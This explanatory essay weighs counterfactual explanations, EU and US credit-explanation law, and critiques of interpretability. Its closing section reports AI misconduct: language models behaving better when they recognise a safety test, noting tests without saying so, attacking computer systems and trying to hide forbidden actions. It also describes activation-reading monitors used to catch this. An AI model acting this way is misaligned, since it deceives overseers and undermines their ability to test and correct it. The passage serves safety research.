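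For two black students, the program changed race as well as the exam score. In one explanation, the student would have had an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 and been white. No student can act on this explanation, but it is strong evidence that the prediction depended on race, so it could support a challenge.

### Two true explanations of one refusal

The applicant to the invented lender would have scored 20 without the late payment or 30 with low debt, and either change would have led to approval. If the lender's four groups of borrowers are the same size, the two changes are equally large by the measure above, so the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

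The choice of which reason to give affects what the applicant does next. If the late payment was the bank's mistake and the letter mentions only debt, the applicant may never learn that correcting the record would be enough to get the loan. If the record is accurate and the letter mentions only the late payment, the applicant may wait for it to get old when paying off the debt would have been quicker.

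*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2026 paper, separates necessary reasons from sufficient ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. In the lender's case, removing the late payment is sufficient for approval but not necessary, because paying off the debt would also work. An applicant who is told about one sufficient change could easily mistake it for the only one.

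The lender could send both statements. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals where that is more informative. This is easy with two features, but a model with 50 could have thousands of counterfactuals, and someone would have to choose a few.

### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that make explanations that pick out only a few features look more useful than they are.

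An explanation that tells a person which feature to change assumes that the change corresponds to something they can do. An applicant whose refusal letter says they need a higher income might change jobs, but this would reset their length of employment, which the model may also count, so they could reach the suggested income and still be refused. If they wait for a raise instead, both features improve, and they may need less extra income than the letter said.

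The second assumption is that training data can show what size of change in one feature is equivalent to a given change in another. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $7,000 more income or one more year in the same job. In one lender's data, a year of employment is equivalent to $5,000 of income, so the extra year is the smaller change, but in another's it is equivalent to $10,000, so the extra income is the smaller change. The two lenders would give this applicant different advice, although the effort each change takes doesn't depend on the lender.

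Third, the explanation treats the loan as the person's only concern. Someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance would be unwise to stay in their current one just to improve a credit score. The lender could tailor its advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this conflict an autonomy paradox.

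Finally, the explanation assumes that the model is stable, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two outcomes. A lender may retrain its model before the applicant has saved enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant could overshoot. And the change needed to get a loan at a high interest rate may differ from the change needed to get one at a low rate. The lender could choose which rate to explain, perhaps the most profitable one.

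These objections are much weaker when a person uses a counterfactual to contest a decision than when they use it as advice about the future. If the lender recorded a late payment that never happened, correcting the record changes one feature, requires no sacrifice in other parts of the applicant's life and can happen at once. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point when they defend treating features as independent, which is reasonable for finding errors in data. They add that a person who does not know which data mattered may have to check tens of thousands of items.

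The lender's power to choose which features an explanation mentions is a problem for both uses. A lender that prefers changes people can easily make will tend to leave features such as race out of the explanation, though they may be the best grounds for a challenge. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to at least disclose how they generate explanations.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has a right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The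 word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introductory text. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) has made that reading out of date. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received, including a score, showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy.

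The court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result, mainly so that they can contest it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a concise and intelligible form, even if the model is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The judgment also binds other national courts that face a similar issue (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025).

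A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

This comes close to meeting Lipton's first condition. A description of the procedure a company says it applied is false if the company used a different one, as Dun & Bradstreet seems to have done. But CK could hardly have proved this from the explanation alone. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she would need the formula, the value assigned to each of her features, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The judgment doesn't entitle her to all of this, so she may have to rely on an authority or a court to check the explanation.

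The right to contest partly meets the second condition, but the regulation does not say what must happen after a challenge. Wachter and colleagues describe several possibilities. If the applicant successfully challenges the late payment, and an employee corrects the data and runs the model again, the score changes to 20 and the lender approves the loan. If an employee instead ignores the model and makes a new judgment, showing that the model's reasons were wrong may achieve little. The new decision would also no longer be solely automated, so the applicant would lose these protections against it.

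The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA made it harder for a lender to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having a loan officer sign every refusal. Under the judgment, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

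The AI Act's *Article 86* covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing industry association, confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

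It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation under Article 86 yet. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so on the wording it has applied since August. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no credit model is legally high-risk and nobody has the right to an explanation.

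The same regulation largely exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that keeps an old model might therefore avoid Article 86 for years.

Article 86 meets only part of Lipton's standard, even when it clearly applies. A stated "main element" of a decision can be false, which gives the person something to dispute. But the article provides no procedure for changing the decision, so the person must find one elsewhere in the law.

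### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Barocas and colleagues quote the requirement that lenders disclose "the actual reasons for denial". That wording does not exempt complex models, and the duty would remain even if guidance about such models were withdrawn, because it comes from a statute and a regulation.

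The official interpretation gives lenders a good deal of freedom in how they identify a principal reason. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Debt | 10 | 18 | 22 |

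Employment is the main reason under the first method, with a shortfall of 10 points compared with 8 for debt. Debt is the main reason under the second, with a shortfall of 12 points compared with 7 for employment. Neither method shows what would have been enough to get the loan.

The interpretation also lets a lender leave out how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender may list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. An applicant can check whether the lender has the right dates, but cannot dispute the direction or size of the factor's effect, because the notice does not state either. The rule therefore meets Lipton's first condition only for errors in the data. It does less for the second, because a duty to give reasons does not require the lender to reconsider when a reason turns out to be wrong.

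### Challenging a decision without seeing the model

A loan applicant can dispute a fact without knowing how the model works. For example, an applicant only needs to learn that a late payment affected the decision and prove that it never happened. If the applicant suspects that the lender misreported what the model did, somebody has to run the model again, but that person does not need to understand its calculations either.

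Explanations detailed enough to be useful can also reveal the model. The invented lender's applicant knows their own score of 70, and the two counterfactuals reveal the scores of 20 and 30, so only one of the four scores remains unknown. Larger models are harder to reconstruct, but not always by much. Someone can work out every weight in a linear model with 50 features from 51 well-chosen scores. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist tools that let people try out many changes. Sending secrets to an authority or court, as the European judgment requires, avoids some of this conflict.

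Counterfactuals are least helpful when the applicant's complaint is about the rule itself. Suppose the lender secretly adds 25 points to the score of everyone in one ethnic group. A member of that group with a late payment and low debt scores 55 and is refused, while anyone else with the same record scores 30 and gets the loan. The lender can truthfully tell the refused applicant that they would have been approved without the late payment, since their score would then be 35. The applicant would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

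Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that it was irrelevant. They think statistical analysis of many decisions is generally a better way to find systematic bias. In this example, comparing the lender's decisions about people with the same payment record and debt would expose the extra 25 points without anyone looking inside the model. A single applicant does not have those records, but the GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to demand them.

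## What critics say should be done instead

Regulators can find a lender's hidden discrimination by comparing its decisions, without an explanation of its model. Critics of interpretability claims disagree about what lenders should do instead of, or as well as, explaining their models. Under each of four proposals, the hypothetical lender would have to do something different.

| Proposal | What the lender would have to do |
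|---|---|
| Qualify the word "interpretable" | Say in which sense its model is interpretable, with evidence |
| Use interpretable models | Decide by a formula people can read, not by a black box with explanations |
| Pursue the ends directly | Test its decisions for discrimination and errors |
| Certify | Have independent experts test the model, and tell applicants the result |

### Saying which kind of interpretability

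Lipton proposes the smallest change, which is that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should say in what sense and give evidence. A model can be interpretable in one sense and not in another, so nobody can test a claim that doesn't specify the sense.

A qualified claim can be true but useless to a lay user. For example, it would not help the refused applicant if the lender wrote that its model was decomposable. Lipton's supporters can reply that the claim would help an auditor, who could ask the lender what each number in the model means. But the proposal leaves open what kind of model the lender should use.

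### Using models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, does settle it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An explanation of a black box cannot match it everywhere. If it did, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. People who cannot tell when an explanation is wrong cannot trust it, or the model it describes.
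3. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, developers can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as any black box.
5. They should therefore do so, and stop explaining black boxes.

The first premise is nearly right about explanations that imitate a whole model. Suppose the lender used a huge neural network that gave the same four scores as the lender's formula. A table of those scores would match the network's outputs perfectly, and the lender might as well use the table. But an explanation can match perfectly and still be impossible to understand, as a list of the network's billion weights would be.

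Rudin supports the second premise with the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time. A tenth of such explanations are wrong, so Rudin concludes that people cannot trust them. This standard seems too strict for a developer who is looking for faults and can allow for the error rate, but it is more reasonable for a defendant, who gets one explanation and cannot tell whether it is wrong.

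An imitation of a model may use different features from the model itself, even if their predictions almost always agree. In 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, of racial bias. ProPublica's journalists had fitted a linear model to the program's scores, and that model used race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't take race as an input. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

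### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

COMPAS also provides Rudin's best-known evidence for the fourth premise. It uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A program called CORELS, trained on records from Broward County in Florida, produced a complete rival model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
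- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

The two models had similar rates of right and wrong predictions. CORELS chooses its rules by making

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

as small as possible. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including. Suppose three rules misclassify 34 percent of cases and ten rules misclassify 30 percent. The totals are 0.37 and 0.40, so the program prefers the three rules.

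Short models also reduce clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1 percent chance of entering each answer wrongly, about 73 percent of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 percent of those with three answers. Judges can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

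The comparison with COMPAS shows that a secret model need not be more accurate than a public one, but it is poor evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, the black boxes did no better than interpretable models, and an additive model by her own team won a prize.

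Understanding how a model works can even improve its accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on the same data. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, simple models exist. Many different models usually fit a limited set of records almost equally well. Rudin calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the group is varied enough, it probably includes at least one simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a given problem.

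The fourth premise is most convincing for tables of meaningful features, such as debts and late payments. For pictures, Rudin describes neural networks that identify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of training pictures. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But users can see only which parts the network matched, not how it learned to measure similarity, so these networks are much less interpretable than a model with three rules.

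The most serious objection is Lipton's warning about patients whose doctors use a simpler but less accurate model. Rudin replies that none of the many high-stakes problems she has worked on has needed a black box, and suggests two laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

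The weaker law seems better, because it would produce evidence about each case instead of assuming the answer. Companies might not try very hard to find a good interpretable model, since they can charge for a black box's predictions but not for three published rules. But a rival or a university could embarrass them by finding one. Neither law alone would help lay users much, since in the apartment-price experiments people who could see a simple model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes.

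### Pursuing fairness and reliability directly

Rudin still treats interpretability as something developers should aim for. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that the aim itself is a mistake.

1. "Interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can establish that a technical feature provides it.
2. People mostly want it as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination.
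3. There are other ways to achieve those ends.
4. Making interpretability the goal diverts attention from the other ways.
5. People should therefore discuss the ends directly where they can.

Krishnan adds that even a full account of how a model reached its output would not justify the output. *Against Interpretability* compares this to asking someone for their reasons and hearing how their neurons fired.

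One objection is that the goals, such as fairness, are no clearer than interpretability. Datta and colleagues count more than 21 formal definitions of fairness, most of which belong to three families. By one standard, a hypothetical lender treats two groups equally if, in each group, it refuses 80 percent of the people who would default and 10 percent of those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
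|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
| Refused, would default | 40 | 16 |
| Refused, would repay | 5 | 8 |
| Share of applicants refused | 45% | 24% |
| Share of refused applicants who would default | 89% | 67% |

The lender is unfair to group A under a second standard, equal rates of refusal, and unfair to group B under a third, which requires a refusal to be equally good evidence of default in both groups. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot meet all three standards unless it is trivial. Asking the public does not resolve the conflict either. Datta and colleagues cite research in which people who better understood the requirement of equal rates liked it less.

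Krishnan's defenders can reply that this conflict exists whether or not anyone can interpret the model. The lender still has to choose one of the three standards, and each is at least precise enough to test.

People can miss faults they have not thought to test for, as the asthma rule showed, and this objection is harder to answer. It is a good reason to keep using interpretability to search for unexpected faults, even if interpretability is not a goal in itself. Krishnan allows for this, conceding that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

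Grote takes a similar position on medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem to the extent that it stops a model from working in new settings or leads doctors to make worse decisions with it.

### Certifying models instead of explaining them

Testing a model for fairness or reliability takes records and skills that lay users lack. Afroogh and colleagues propose leaving this testing to experts. They criticize post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, but exempt inherently interpretable models.

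1. An explanation serves lay users only if it is both faithful and easy to understand.
2. For complex models, faithful explanations are too complicated and simple ones are unfaithful.
3. People can safely rely on things they don't understand if experts have tested them.
4. Experts should therefore test and certify models, and lay users should rely on the certified outputs.

Afroogh and colleagues call the second premise the Deep-Superficial Paradox. The difficulty is real, but it is not a paradox, because a counterfactual explanation can be both simple and exact.

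They also offer a formal argument, the Proxy Model Paradox, about using a simpler model (M₂) to explain a black box (M₁). If M₂ matches M₁ completely, M₁ was not a black box and M₂ is unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, the relation between the two is opaque, so explaining it requires M₃, then M₄, and so on without end.

The first half repeats Rudin's premise, but the second half doesn't follow, because people can check an incomplete explanation without another model. If M₂ refuses everyone with a late payment, running it on the lender's four groups shows that it is wrong about one of them.

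Afroogh and colleagues then list five assumptions that they consider false:

- Explaining a model's algorithm is always necessary or helpful for trust.
- AI reasons in much the same way as people do.
- Both people and AI form knowledge largely by computing from data.
- AI can form reliable knowledge without continuing feedback from experts.
- Explanations bring users' trust to the right level.

The first and last assumptions matter most for lay users, and the experiments on over-reliance give good reason to doubt both. Afroogh and colleagues add a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased model with explanations. The explanations did not help them notice the bias. The other three assumptions are less relevant, since a lender doesn't have to believe any of them to tell an applicant which late payment it counted.

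These critics base their idea of certification on medicine. People have taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works, because trials showed that it was effective. Experts in each field would agree on standard tests for machine-learning models, document how a model performs and keep checking its accuracy in use. Lay users would then rely on the model because they trust the experts, which Afroogh and colleagues call a "reliance-trust chain".

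Afroogh and colleagues oppose keeping the explanations and having experts check them. They argue that an expert's approval cannot make an unfaithful explanation faithful and would only make it more convincing.

### Whether certification only moves the problem

Lay users who cannot judge a model may also be unable to judge its certifier. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that powerful interests could capture the certification process, that experts have their own biases, and that some people would lack access to certified experts. Rudin compares companies that sell black boxes to the credit rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis, because in both cases those who profit from an assessment are not necessarily held responsible for its mistakes. The comparison is even more worrying for certification, since rating agencies are themselves a kind of certifier.

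Certification moves trust to someone else, which can be an improvement because a certifier with a lender's records can run tests that no applicant could run alone. The applicant's trust is warranted if the certifier would withdraw its approval when the model got worse. That depends on things the public can at least ask about, such as who pays the certifier, how often it repeats the tests and whether it has ever failed a model.

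Drugs are easier to certify than models, however, because a tablet's ingredients stay the same, while a lender may retrain its model every few months. A certificate also describes performance over many cases, so applicants who were refused would still need the reasons for their own refusal to find out, for example, that the lender had recorded a late payment that never happened.

### What explanations are still good for

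Critics accept that explanations help developers. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one kind of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this. Afroogh and colleagues would keep tools such as LIME and SHAP for finding faults, as long as nobody presents the results to users as reasons for a decision.

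Recent work on language models supports the defenders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes safety tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

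*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a language model's internal activity into text. One language model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model had registered that it was in a test without mentioning it. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods, which few lay users could do.

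The case for explaining outputs to lay users is narrower. Explanations helped people with large mazes and often help doctors with scans, and in both cases people have something to check the explanation against. This supports giving explanations selectively, which Afroogh and colleagues' general case against them does not rule out.

### A change of aim among specialists

Specialists have also become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for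 Interpretability*.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why. The team already monitors models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

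The announcement is evidence against promising lay users a full explanation of a large network, since specialists with complete access to the models have set that goal aside for now. It doesn't support abandoning interpretability, because Lindsey argues that safety work needs more of it. Interpretability tools are for people who investigate and monitor models, and the announcement does not present them as a way to win users' trust.

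Some researchers still want to understand whole systems. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires this understanding and that explaining a model piece by piece does not provide it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, offers the optimistic working hypothesis that networks are understandable as they are. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the units in the last layer of an early image network, but they could interpret 99 to 100 percent in a version with ordinary design improvements. Even if the hypothesis is correct, a loan applicant could not read through millions of units, and someone would still have to choose which to mention.
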